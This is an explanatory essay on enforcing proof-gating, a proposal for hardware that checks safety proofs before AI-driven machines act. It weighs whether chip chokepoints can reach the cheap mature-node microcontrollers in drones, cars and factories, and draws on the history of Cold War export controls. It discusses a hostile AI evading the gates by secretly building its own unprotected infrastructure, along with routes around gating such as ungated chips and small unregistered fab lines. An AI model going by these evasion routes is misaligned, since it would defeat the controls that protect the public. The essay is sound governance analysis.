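# Mature-node chips as a gap in semiconductor chokepoint strategies

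## Proof-gating and the chips it would have to reach

Mature-node chips are semiconductors made with older generations of manufacturing technology, usually those named 28 nanometres and above. They include most microcontrollers. A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on one chip, with its own processor, memory and input/output. It typically runs a single machine or part of one, such as a pump, a car window or a drone's rotor. Governments that try to control technology through the chip industry have mostly focused on the newest chips and the equipment for producing them, which only a few firms make. A stage of supply controlled by so few firms is usually called a chokepoint, because those who control it can deny the product to everyone else.

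Some AI safety researchers would also use such control to enforce proof-gating, a requirement that dangerous machines act only after secure hardware has checked a proof that the action meets a formal specification. Somebody would have to build that requirement into chips and keep chips without it out of dangerous machines. It is fairly easy to name the firms that could do both for the chips that train and run AI models, but much harder for the chips that control motors and valves.

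### The proposal

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research proposed this form of proof-gating in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They note that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world, so they propose guarding the actions. Nobody needs to understand or trust the AI, but it must supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and trusted hardware must check the proof before the action is carried out.

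*Proof-carrying code* is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. The computer scientist George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for modest guarantees such as type safety (roughly, that a program never mistakes one kind of data for another). Tegmark and Omohundro think it can now go much further, because AI can find proofs too complex for people to construct. *Provably compliant hardware* is hardware that provably meets a specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the type of processor that does most AI computing) that will not run code without a proof. A *provable contract* is the gate itself, secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. The word "contract" comes from the "smart contracts" of blockchains.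 A provable contract should make a breach physically impossible, rather than leave a court to punish it afterwards.

For example, a delivery drone's specification might require it to stay out of the airspace around an airport. The flight software computes a route and a proof that a drone of this weight, with these rotors and in this much wind, will stay outside that airspace. A secure chip between the flight software and the motors holds the specification and a proof checker, and releases commands to the motors only if it receives a proof that passes. The chip's position matters because a builder who wires an ordinary controller directly to the same motors can fly the drone anywhere.

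The gate could be small and cheap because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so searching all of them quickly becomes hopeless. Checking a finished proof only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, whose checker takes up 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. Finding a proof gets easier if the searcher can split the goal into parts. If one long proof would require searching 2^(2n) strings, two proofs of half the length would require searching 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20, that reduces the search from about a trillion strings to about two million. In 2022 a group at Meta had an AI system prove 82.6% of Metamath's theorems, and AI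 has become far better at finding proofs since then. The proposal lets the AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

They also expect the checking to slow computers down little, because an operating system can keep a record of which proofs it has already checked. This works well for software, which stays the same from one run to the next, but less well for physical actions. The drone's route, load and wind differ on every flight, so the gate may need a fresh proof each time, and a long proof takes time and memory even when checking is simple.

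Checking a proof takes little computation, but other parts of the work are harder. People have to write the specification, and Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody yet knows how to state "Don't harm humans" formally. They would begin with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. A proof about a motor also applies only to a mathematical model of the motor, and they list as an open problem how to bound the difference between model and device for everything "from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers". The gate also needs reliable sensors and a defence against people who open the case. The standard defence is to erase the cryptographic keys when the device detects tampering, but an attacker who only wants to disable the device could trigger the erasure deliberately.

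In online discussions, one reader reminded Omohundro that formal verification of hardware goes back to the 1980s. Omohundro replied that chip companies mostly verify that their digital circuits compute correctly, which leaves physical attacks open. He gave the example of Rowhammer, in which a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows, which can expose cryptographic keys. Another reader objected that a hostile AI could avoid the protected infrastructure and secretly build its own. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge. His long-term designs need every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the years before that exists would be the most dangerous. This concession is serious for cheap chips, because anyone can already buy ordinary microcontrollers without having to build a hidden supply.

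### Which devices, and in what order

Tegmark and Omohundro consider an attack in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, get a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Proof-gating would give several chances to stop them. Data-centre GPUs would not run uncertified AI programs, and chip plants would not sell GPUs that lacked the checks. DNA synthesizers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. Elsewhere in the paper, they extend proof-gating to robots, chemical synthesis, critical infrastructure, military drones and the machines that make GPUs.

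The proof-gating proposal gives first priority to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. The GPUs that run advanced AI come next, along with the factories that make them and those factories' supply chains, since control of that sector could also slow the advance of frontier AI. Drones, robots and motors have no definite place in the order, although advanced drone manufacturing appears in a list of high-risk facilities that need protection. Omohundro later gave them more weight because he expected that progress in drones, humanoid robots and autonomous vehicles would create a need for provable constraints on many kinds of physical system.

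Enforcement depends on the chip inside each device. AI accelerators, meaning GPUs and other processors built for AI, are made with leading-edge processes, the newest generations of chip manufacturing. The controllers in pumps, locks, synthesizers and small drones are mostly made with older processes. Some devices use both, such as a self-driving car that has a leading-edge processor to interpret its camera images but usually relays that processor's commands to the brakes through cheaper chips.

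Weapons sites and high-containment laboratories are few and already guarded, so a government can refit them one at a time without any control over the chip trade. A strategy that works through chip supply therefore adds little for these sites, which are at the top of the list, but a great deal for GPUs. It is hardest to apply to the machines that Tegmark and Omohundro mention less precisely, which are also by far the most numerous.

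### How chips are made

A chip starts as part of a silicon disc called a wafer. The factory, or fab, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projects a pattern onto it, develops the layer like a photograph, and then etches away or adds material where the pattern allows. Repeating this cycle dozens of times builds up the transistors and the wiring that connects them. Finally, the wafer is tested and cut into chips, and each chip is packaged in a protective case with electrical connections.

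Lithography projects the chip's pattern onto the wafer and limits how small the features can be. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. Older tools use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which has a wavelength more than ten times shorter. DUV tools are either "dry" or "immersion"; immersion tools hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the pattern. A fab needs EUV to make the most advanced chips, but not to make 28-nanometre or older chips.

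A process node is one generation of chip manufacturing technology. Each node is named after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, though the number stopped matching any real dimension of the transistor long ago. Leading-edge nodes now have names such as 3 and 2 nanometres.

Many companies that sell chips do not make them. LaPedus explains in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground* that foundries are firms that manufacture chips for other companies. Nvidia designs its AI chips, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC produces them. Other firms, such as Intel, design chips and run their own fabs.

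### The case for control at the leading edge

Anyone who wanted to put a rule into every AI accelerator would have to deal with only a few firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration at each stage of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities use. The index is the sum of the squared percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. United States agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000 because one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines. Advanced packaging, which joins an AI processor to its memory, scores 8,100, with one firm doing close to 90% of the work. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need scores 4,174, with three firms supplying essentially all of it. Cloud computing is less concentrated, at 1,410.

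TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9%, the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4%, UMC 3.9% and GlobalFoundries 3.2%. These shares cover all foundry work, including old nodes, and they overstate TSMC's share of the chips made because a leading-edge wafer costs far more than a mature one. Squaring the shares puts the whole foundry market at about 5,300 on the index. Without TSMC, the remaining foundries score about 1,300, which is below the American threshold. The comparison is rough, since TSMC also has mature lines and Samsung sells leading-edge capacity, but it gives some idea of how much of the industry's concentration comes from one company.

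TSMC has rivals at the newest node. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre products to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of the first device with a TSMC 2-nanometre chip. There are still only three gatekeepers, and all of them depend on ASML for their EUV machines.

Chip design is also concentrated. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of total AI computing power, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Chips designed by Google and Amazon make up most of the rest, but both companies also rely on TSMC for production, so competition among designers does not weaken the chokepoint at the foundry. Just five buyers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held a combined 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024,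 according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

Proposals for governance mechanisms inside chips build on these facts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a training run used, show which other chips they are connected to, prove where they are, or stop working without a valid licence. It names TSMC, Nvidia and ASML as the companies that make hardware a promising way to govern AI, and notes that most such companies are in countries allied with the United States. It says the mechanisms should target frontier AI development.

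O'Gara and colleagues also cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. They see this as good news, because a rule for those chips would hardly affect anyone else. But the figure is a warning for proof-gating, which would have to reach the chips that run physical machines, which are not high-end AI chips.

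### What makes a chokepoint

A government needs more than market share to have power over a supply chain. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces such power to authority over the hubs of global economic networks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each newcomer gains by joining the one everyone else already uses. The paper's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms used it, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or limit or penalise other parties' use of it (the "chokepoint effect").

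To exploit a hub, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions capable of using that position. The United States had jurisdiction over the big internet companies and collected enormous amounts of information through them, which gave it a panopticon. It did not have a chokepoint, because it had no legal means of making those companies cut other countries off.

Farrell and Newman also limit the scope of their theory. They argue that oil markets offer "no single point of control" because they have so many suppliers, and they expect the same of other commodities that many firms sell without a shared network. Microcontrollers resemble oil only in part. Many companies sell them, but one company's microcontroller rarely fits into the socket of another's, and the software may need rewriting. Each buyer can be tied to one supplier for a year or two even when the market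 has plenty, so counting suppliers isn't enough to determine whether the theory applies.

### Four questions for every control

The cases that follow range from Cold War export controls to the certification of vehicles. The same four questions apply to each:

1. How many gatekeepers are there?
2. How soon can a buyer find a substitute?
3. Can the gatekeeper see where the product goes?
4. Does the control reach equipment already in use?

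Counting gatekeepers requires choosing the right stage of the supply chain. A thousand distributors may sell a chip that only five factories make, using tools from two suppliers. If the gatekeepers are subject to the laws of different countries, those countries have to act together.

Edward Fishman, a former US State Department sanctions official, told Diggle and Bartholomew (2025) in *How are the US and China weaponising the global economy?* that if a country that made 90% of the world's clothing stopped selling T-shirts, its customers could set up their own industry within months. Replacing China's refined rare earths, he said, would take many years. How long replacement takes depends on factors that market share doesn't measure, including switching costs, inventories, the time needed to build new capacity, and qualification, the testing a buyer requires before it accepts a new chip or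 supplier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists all of these as sources of chokepoint power.

Price is a weak obstacle. As Akimitsu observes, an upstream input is usually such a small part of a product's cost that even a steep rise in its price hardly matters, and only the loss of the input hurts. A buyer under an embargo can therefore afford to pay a smuggler many times the normal price for a cheap chip. Using a chokepoint also tends to weaken it. Farrell and Newman report that when the United States moved to cut the Chinese firm ZTE out of global supply chains, the Chinese government appears to have begun a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Proof-gating also has its own weakness, since an evader can use any ungated chip that can drive the motor, even an old or inferior one.

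Chips differ from bank payments most in how visible their movements are. A payment message identifies the sender and the recipient, but a chip carries no such record once it has passed through a distributor or two. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that even AI accelerators, which are expensive and comparatively few, have been diverted on a large scale to countries under US export controls, and they propose location verification partly for that reason.

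The theory of hubs offers little guidance on equipment already in use, because its main examples are services. A bank that loses access to SWIFT is affected at its next payment, whereas a chip keeps working after its maker cuts off the customer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the existing stock of AI chips is equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. O'Gara and colleagues think software updates might add some of their mechanisms to existing hardware. For future GPUs, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a more radical "crypto drip", in which a chip would need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running and a regulator could shut it down by withholding them. This would in effect turn the chip from a product into a service, but it would not affect a controller made without a token requirement.

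## The controllers in a drone, a car and a factory

An actuator is a part that turns an electrical command into a physical effect, such as a motor, valve, pump or relay. A command usually passes through several kinds of chip on its way to an actuator. Sensors measure what the machine is doing. A microcontroller compares the measurements with the command and calculates how the actuator should respond. Analog chips handle continuously varying signals, such as the voltage from a thermometer, and keep the electricity supply steady. Power chips switch the currents that actuators need, which are large enough to destroy a microcontroller.

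### A command's path through three machines

The Pixhawk 6X is a flight controller for commercial and research drones that runs PX4, an open-source flight program. PX4's *Holybro Pixhawk 6X* lists the main processor as an STMicroelectronics microcontroller that runs at up to 480 MHz and has 1 megabyte of working memory. A second microcontroller, which handles input and output, runs at 24 MHz and has 8 kilobytes of working memory. The board also has three motion sensors, two air-pressure sensors, a magnetic compass, and 16 outputs for motors and other actuators.

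PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows a chain of control loops, each of which sets the target for the next. If a pilot or a navigation program tells a drone to move ten metres north, the position loop calculates how the drone should move, which determines how far it should tilt. The attitude loop compares that tilt with the present one and sets a target rate of rotation. The rate loop converts that target into thrust for each rotor. In some flight modes the pilot sets the tilt directly, and the software skips the position loop. Each motor usually has its own speed controller, with a small microcontroller and six power transistors that feed current to the motor's coils in turn. A four-rotor drone built this way has about six microcontrollers, six sensor chips and 24 power transistors, as well as its radio and satellite receiver.

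Mass-produced drones fit similar functions into less space. KrASIA's *Teardown of DJI drone reveals secrets of its competitive pricing* describes how the newspaper Nikkei and the Tokyo research firm Fomalhaut Techno Solutions took apart a DJI Mavic Air 2, a 2020 model that sold for about $750. They counted 230 components worth about $135 in total, with ten chips on the main board. About 80% of the components were types also used in phones and personal computers. A Fomalhaut official said only the chips controlling the propellers were exclusive to DJI. DJI could therefore put a gate into a part it already controls, but a builder who uses a board like the Pixhawk can buy the same function off the shelf.

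To brake, a car's driver-assistance computer sends a message over the car's internal network to the brake control unit. A microcontroller in that unit reads the wheel-speed sensors and calculates the right pressure for each wheel. Power chips then open valves and run a pump. Steering, propulsion and energy management have their own controllers. Yole Group's *Microcontrollers Enter a New Growth Cycle as the Market Targets US$34 Billion* notes that carmakers require microcontrollers for these systems to meet special safety and reliability standards.

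A new car is commonly said to contain about 1,000 to 3,000 chips of all kinds. Sales figures suggest that roughly 30 to 50 of them are microcontrollers. Semiconductor Digest (2022), using data from the market research firm IC Insights, put 2021 microcontroller sales at $19.6 billion, with cars accounting for a little over 40%. Manufacturers built about 80 million vehicles that year, so the average vehicle contained about $100 worth of microcontrollers. The estimate assumes a price of $2 to $3 each. Carmakers have trouble doing without any of them. During the pandemic, according to Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, the lack of a single chip could stop an assembly line, and some buyers received new cars without heated seats.

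Factories run much of their equipment with programmable logic controllers. A controller repeats a short cycle, typically lasting milliseconds, in which it reads all its inputs, runs the operator's program and sets all its outputs. If the program has to close a valve when a tank is full, an analog chip converts the level sensor's signal into a number, the processor compares it with the limit, and a power chip or relay cuts the current to the valve. Small models can run on microcontrollers in about the same class as the drone's, while larger ones use more powerful embedded processors. The number of chips depends on how much equipment the controller runs, because manufacturers sell inputs and outputs in modules, each with its own electronics. Sixteen outputs might need two eight-channel driver chips, or sixteen relays.

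### Nodes and prices

Rhodium Group says mature-node chips range from specialised 28-nanometre microcontrollers to off-the-shelf 350-nanometre power components. Nodes between 20 and 40 nanometres are popular for microcontrollers. People in the industry call 28 nanometres the "forever node" because it is cheap and good enough for many cars and factories. STMicroelectronics makes the Pixhawk's main processor at 40 nanometres. Motion sensors contain tiny moving structures, so a node number is of little use in describing them. Power chips gain little from newer nodes because very small transistors cannot withstand high voltages.

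The average microcontroller cost 64 cents in 2021, according to IC Insights, which expected the price to rise by 3.5% a year. That would have brought it to about 73 cents in 2025, but TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast $1.01 for that year, even after a five-cent fall. Manufacturers raised prices again in early 2026, according to Liu and Chen's *MCU makers raise prices as packaging costs surge*. These averages include the simple chips in bank and identity cards. A fast microcontroller like the Pixhawk's main processor costs several times the average. Most sensor, analog and power chips in small machines cost between a few cents and a few dollars. Fomalhaut found that only the battery, the camera and a few other parts in the DJI drone cost more than $10.

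Some cheap chips are hard to replace. Rhodium Group considers microcontrollers substantially harder to swap than analog and power chips, most of which do not depend on software. Open-source software removes some of the difficulty of replacing a microcontroller. Dronecode's *Announcing the Pixhawk FMUv6X RT* introduced a version of the Pixhawk flight controller with a microcontroller from NXP, a Dutch company, in place of the STMicroelectronics one. A drone builder who uses PX4, an open-source autopilot, can change suppliers after the project's programmers have done most of the work of adapting the software.

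### Shipments and market share

Manufacturers shipped 30.9 billion microcontrollers in 2021, and IC Insights forecast 35.8 billion for 2026, more than four for every person alive. The forecast dates from early 2022, before a slump in which customers used up their stocks, so the 2026 figure may differ somewhat. Many of these chips never control a machine. In 2018, smartcards made up about 40% of shipments, according to I-Connect007's *MCUs Sales to Reach Record-High Annual Revenues Through 2022*.

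Mature-node chips of all kinds made up 88% of chip sales by volume in 2023 and 40% by value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The briefing puts the usual threshold for a mature node at either 22 or 28 nanometres, but Chinese policy treats 28 nanometres as advanced. *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the term usually excludes memory chips and warns against treating the rest as a single market. A fab that makes power chips for cars cannot quickly switch to making microcontrollers for drones.

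The 40% figure is now badly out of date because AI has pushed up spending on advanced chips and memory. In spring, WSTS (2026), the industry's statistics organisation, forecast that sales of analog chips, most of which come from older nodes, would grow by 10% in 2026. Their share of total chip sales would still fall from 10.9% to 6.3%, because memory sales would more than triple. WSTS has since raised its forecast for total sales in 2026 to $1.8 trillion (EconoTimes, *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion*, 2026). Total sales in 2023 were about $527 billion, so the 40% mature-node share was worth roughly $210 billion. Even if mature-node sales had grown by half since then, they would make up less than a fifth of the 2026 market by value. Gartner (2026), a technology research company, expects AI data centres alone to account for 36.5% of chip revenue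 this year.

### How much computing a control loop needs

Many of PX4's loops are PID controllers, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms that they add together. If *e* is the difference between the target and the measured value, the output is

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d (d*e*/d*t*)

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The *K*s are constants that engineers tune for each machine. On a digital chip, the integral becomes a running total and the derivative becomes a subtraction, so one update takes around ten arithmetic operations. A drone runs a separate loop for each of its three axes of rotation, and its software also filters sensor readings and divides the thrust among the motors.

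At a generous estimate, the basic loops need 2,000 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, or 2 million operations a second. The table compares this with three microcontrollers, assuming one operation per clock cycle, and with Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator that performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

| Processor | Operations per second | Share the control loop uses |
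|---|---|---|
| Pixhawk 6X input/output microcontroller, 24 MHz | 24 million | 8% |
| Small research drone's microcontroller, 168 MHz | 168 million | 1.2% |
| Pixhawk 6X main microcontroller, 480 MHz | 480 million | 0.4% |
| Nvidia H100 | about 1,000 trillion | 0.0000002% |

By this arithmetic, one H100 has enough capacity for 500 million such loops. The comparison somewhat favours the slowest chip, which has no hardware for decimal fractions and would reach this speed only with whole numbers. The program that estimates the drone's position and tilt from its sensors needs much more arithmetic than the PID loops, though it can run less often. The Pixhawk's main microcontroller can run both.

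More sophisticated controllers also fit on small chips. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) replaced the PID loops with a neural network that has 15 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and four outputs for the motors. Each pass takes 15 × 64 + 64 × 32 + 32 × 4 = 3,136 multiplications and about as many additions, roughly three times the assumed 2,000 operations. The entire loop took 137.6 microseconds on the drone's own microcontroller, so 1,000 updates a second would occupy about 14% of the chip's time. A motion-capture system in the room supplied the drone's position, so the drone did not have to work that out itself, which is one of the harder parts of flying.

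*HyperPPO* (2023) used a much smaller network, with a single hidden layer of four neurons, to fly a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone with a 168 MHz microcontroller, along random curves. The training took 500 million simulated steps on other computers, but the finished network ran without them. Builders used to have to retrain such a network for each new drone. *RAPTOR* (2025) trained one that adapts to many different four-rotor drones within moments of taking control, and published tools for running it in several kinds of flight software.

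Microcontrollers can even plan a short way ahead. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model of the machine to predict the results of its next several commands, chooses the best sequence that stays within set limits, carries out the first command, and starts again. *TinyMPC* (2023) made this method, which engineers had long considered too demanding for cheap chips, fast enough for a Crazyflie drone to follow aggressive flight paths while staying within limits on its motors and movements. *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC using an Active-Set Method on Nano-Quadcopters* (2026) reports running a different solving method on the same type of drone, but describes the task as at the limit of the chip's resources.

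### What a small production line can supply

A silicon wafer 200 millimetres across has an area of about 31,400 square millimetres, enough for almost 6,300 chips of 5 square millimetres each. Losses from the wafer's edge, saw cuts between chips, and defects might reduce that to about 5,500 good chips. A line that processes 10,000 wafers a month would produce about 660 million chips a year.

That is about 1.8% of the 35.8 billion microcontrollers forecast for 2026, or about 3% of those left over if smartcards still take 40%. At six microcontrollers per drone, it would be enough for 110 million drones. The estimate depends heavily on chip size. Fast microcontrollers with a lot of memory are larger, and at 20 square millimetres each, the line would make only about a quarter as many. Fabs also rarely run at full capacity. CSIS gives a normal range of 70 to 90%, which would reduce output to between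 460 and 590 million.

An inspector who monitored wafer sales would have to detect very small diversions to find an unregistered line of this size. Wafer makers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment and materials companies. The line would use 5.8 million square inches a year, or 0.045% of that. If every chip measured 5 square millimetres, 54 such lines could make all the world's microcontrollers with 2.4% of the silicon shipped that year.

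### Perception and planning

A control loop that needs 2 million operations a second can keep a drone steady, but it cannot recognise a person or find a way through a forest. If dangerous uses of machines depend on such abilities, a government might not need to control the motor's chip. It could instead require a gate in the more advanced processor that handles vision and planning, since those processors come from fewer factories.

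This argument works best for self-driving cars, which use leading-edge processors, and is weaker for drones. The Pixhawk can connect to an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for running AI on machines, or to a Raspberry Pi Compute Module 4, whose main processor is a 28-nanometre chip. The DJI drone could already track objects and avoid obstacles in 2020 with $135 worth of mostly phone and computer parts. A rule covering every chip capable of this would also cover much of the phone industry. Some perception is also moving onto microcontrollers. Yole Group expects at least 10% of them to have AI features by 2028.

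The planner can also be an AI model in a data centre. It could send a drone its next destination by radio, or tell a factory controller to open a valve, while the local microcontroller handled the fast corrections. A gate on the data centre's GPUs would cover that AI for as long as the machine depended on it. But once the AI has planned a route, a microcontroller with a satellite receiver can follow the list of coordinates without it, just as the Crazyflie could fly with a network that other computers had trained. In a factory, even a single wrong instruction to a valve may be enough to cause harm. The gate would therefore have to catch dangerous plans when the AI made them, before anyone copied them to a cheaper chip.

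### A gate on a mature-node chip

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find, so the gate might also be a mature-node chip. Small security chips for drones are already on sale. The NXP version of the Pixhawk includes a secure element, which stores secret keys and helps verify that a device is genuine. Such a chip normally sits beside the main processor and responds to its requests, so it cannot stop a command on its way to the motors. A gate would have to sit in that path, for example in the input/output microcontroller or in each motor's speed controller.

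The simplest gate would check only who had approved a command. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If well-written software needs about a million clock cycles to verify a signature, a reasonable order of magnitude for modern elliptic-curve signatures on small processors, verification takes 6 milliseconds at 168 MHz and about 40 at 24 MHz. That is fast enough for approving a flight plan but far too slow for 1,000 commands a second. Individual commands could instead carry a message authentication code, which takes a shorter calculation using a secret that both chips share. At an assumed 10,000 cycles each, checking 1,000 a second would take up 6% of the 168 MHz chip's time and 42% of the slower chip's. But a signature proves only that a person or program approved the command, and the approver may have been wrong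 about its safety.

The time needed to check a proof grows with the proof's length. If each step takes 1,000 cycles, a proof of 10,000 steps takes 60 milliseconds at 168 MHz, while one of 10 million steps takes a minute. The shorter check could run before take-off, but neither could run between one motor command and the next. Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. A checker needs the axioms and earlier theorems that the proof relies on. Metamath's main library takes up tens of megabytes, but the Pixhawk's main microcontroller has only 2 megabytes of permanent memory, so designers would have to select a small part of the library for each type of machine.

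Engineers could also do most of the proving in advance. They would prove once, on a large computer, that the drone is safe whenever its planned movements pass a certain numerical test, and the gate would then only have to run the test. A simple model describes a drone with 12 numbers (three each for position, velocity, tilt and rotation) and four motor commands. Predicting one step ahead takes 12 × 12 + 12 × 4 = 192 multiplications, so checking a plan of ten steps takes 1,920. Adding up the products and comparing each result with its limits brings the total to about 4,000 operations. This is twice as many as in the control-loop example, but a microcontroller could still run the test 1,000 times a second. Finding the best ten-step plan takes much more computation, as the predictive controllers on the Crazyflie show.

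The test's model is accurate only while the drone flies fairly gently, and ten steps may cover just a fraction of a second, so the plan must always end in a state from which the drone can still stop safely. The gate must also always finish on time, because a late command can make a drone crash. The 2026 Crazyflie study used a method that lets engineers analyse a solver's running time at the design stage and reject designs that would be too slow. A gate would need a similar guarantee.

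A suitable chip might add a few dollars to a drone with $135 worth of parts, so cost would do little to deter a willing manufacturer. But a manufacturer that didn't want the gate could leave it out, and any fab able to make the gate could also make ordinary microcontrollers without it.

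## CoCom and the Soviet copying of Western chips

From 1949 to 1994, Western governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to try to keep advanced technology, including chips and the equipment for making them, out of the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union badly wanted Western chips and had engineers, factories and money, so its experience is a hard test of whether export controls can deny simple processors to a determined state.

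### The committee and its lists

By the end of the 1980s, CoCom consisted of every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members had signed no treaty, and the Jamestown Foundation (2023) describes the arrangement as a gentlemen's understanding. Each government wrote its own export law, issued its own licences and prosecuted its own smugglers. The committee's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block another's sale of a listed product or keep a new product off the list.

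CoCom kept three lists of controlled goods, covering munitions, nuclear energy and "dual-use" goods (civilian products with military uses). Chips and chipmaking tools were mostly on the dual-use list. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987) explains that the United States also restricted many products that its allies did not, and claimed authority over the resale of American goods from one foreign country to another. The allies accepted this at first because they depended on American aid and protection, and because many of the products had no other supplier.

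Restrictions varied with a product's military importance. Member governments could license exports of the least sensitive dual-use goods to the Soviet bloc at their own discretion, and the United States rarely refused such sales, according to *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, another chapter of the same National Academies study.

When the Soviet Union was preparing its Ryad computers, which copied IBM's System/360, a CIA report noted that CoCom and American rules had so far kept the country from getting the technology to mass-produce integrated circuits. During the détente of the 1970s, however, the United States and its allies approved the export of major semiconductor plants. After the Bucy report, a 1976 study for the Pentagon, many officials in Washington came to believe that controls should focus on manufacturing know-how and equipment rather than finished products.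 Even so, the Soviets could freely buy hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon until about 1980.

Members also interpreted the same list differently. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, American firms unsure whether a product was restricted tended to refuse the order or ask for a licence, while foreign firms were more likely to ship it.

### Espionage and diverted purchases

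Much of what is known about the Soviet response comes from a KGB officer codenamed Farewell, who in 1981 gave French intelligence detailed documents on how Moscow acquired Western technology. The Office of the Secretary of Defense published their main contents in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The CIA probably wrote the report. Robert M. Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy and remarked that the recipient might find the style familiar (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

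The paper describes two programmes. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons production, ran one of them to obtain documents and single samples for designers to study. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year (roughly $1.4 billion in 1980), and the intelligence services did most of the collecting. Through one request, Soviet engineers got an American memory-chip tester and copied its design, which saved them several hundred man-years of work.

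The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran the other programme, which bought equipment in bulk for production lines. In one year in the early 1970s, it illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers (which grow the silicon that is cut into wafers), 99 diffusion furnaces (which add the impurities that make transistors work) and 10 mask aligners (the lithography tools of the time). Over about a decade, the Soviets obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of which were not subject to export restrictions. The Pentagon paper suggests that a single operation may sometimes have supplied an entire production line.

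Traders also shipped finished chips to the Soviet bloc, perhaps as many as 100 million a year. The Micro-80, a Soviet hobby computer from 1983, needed about 200 chips, so that many would have been enough for half a million of them a year.

Much of the trade went through private dealers who worked for a fee or commission, as dealers for Russian buyers have done since 2022. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that had taken part. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time had more than 75 companies. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviets seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips, through front firms in South Africa and West Germany. The Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* records that some of the equipment arrived.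 Customs officers were unlikely to spot such goods in transit because they were few for the volume of trade and hesitated to open sealed shipments in customs-free zones without strong evidence.

The National Academies panel concluded that the controls delayed Soviet purchases and made them more expensive, but "rarely" stopped them completely. Its study cites intelligence estimates that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for smuggled technology, and the Farewell documents indicate that they met only about a third of their requirements each year. By the Soviets' own count, about 70% of what they acquired in the West was under some form of export control. That share was the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when controls were looser. This is weak evidence that tightening the controls failed, because longer control lists would also have covered more of the Soviets' purchases.

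### From the Intel 8080 to the 580

In April 1974, Intel introduced the 8080, a processor with about 5,000 transistors that handled data eight bits at a time. Intel expected customers to put it in cash registers, terminals and industrial robots. According to *The Story of the Soviet 8080 Processor* (Yakovlev, 2021), the Kiev Institute of Microdevices began work on a copy in August 1976 and finished the first prototypes in 1977–78. The earliest known use of the copy was in a Soviet industrial computer in 1979, about five years after Intel's launch.

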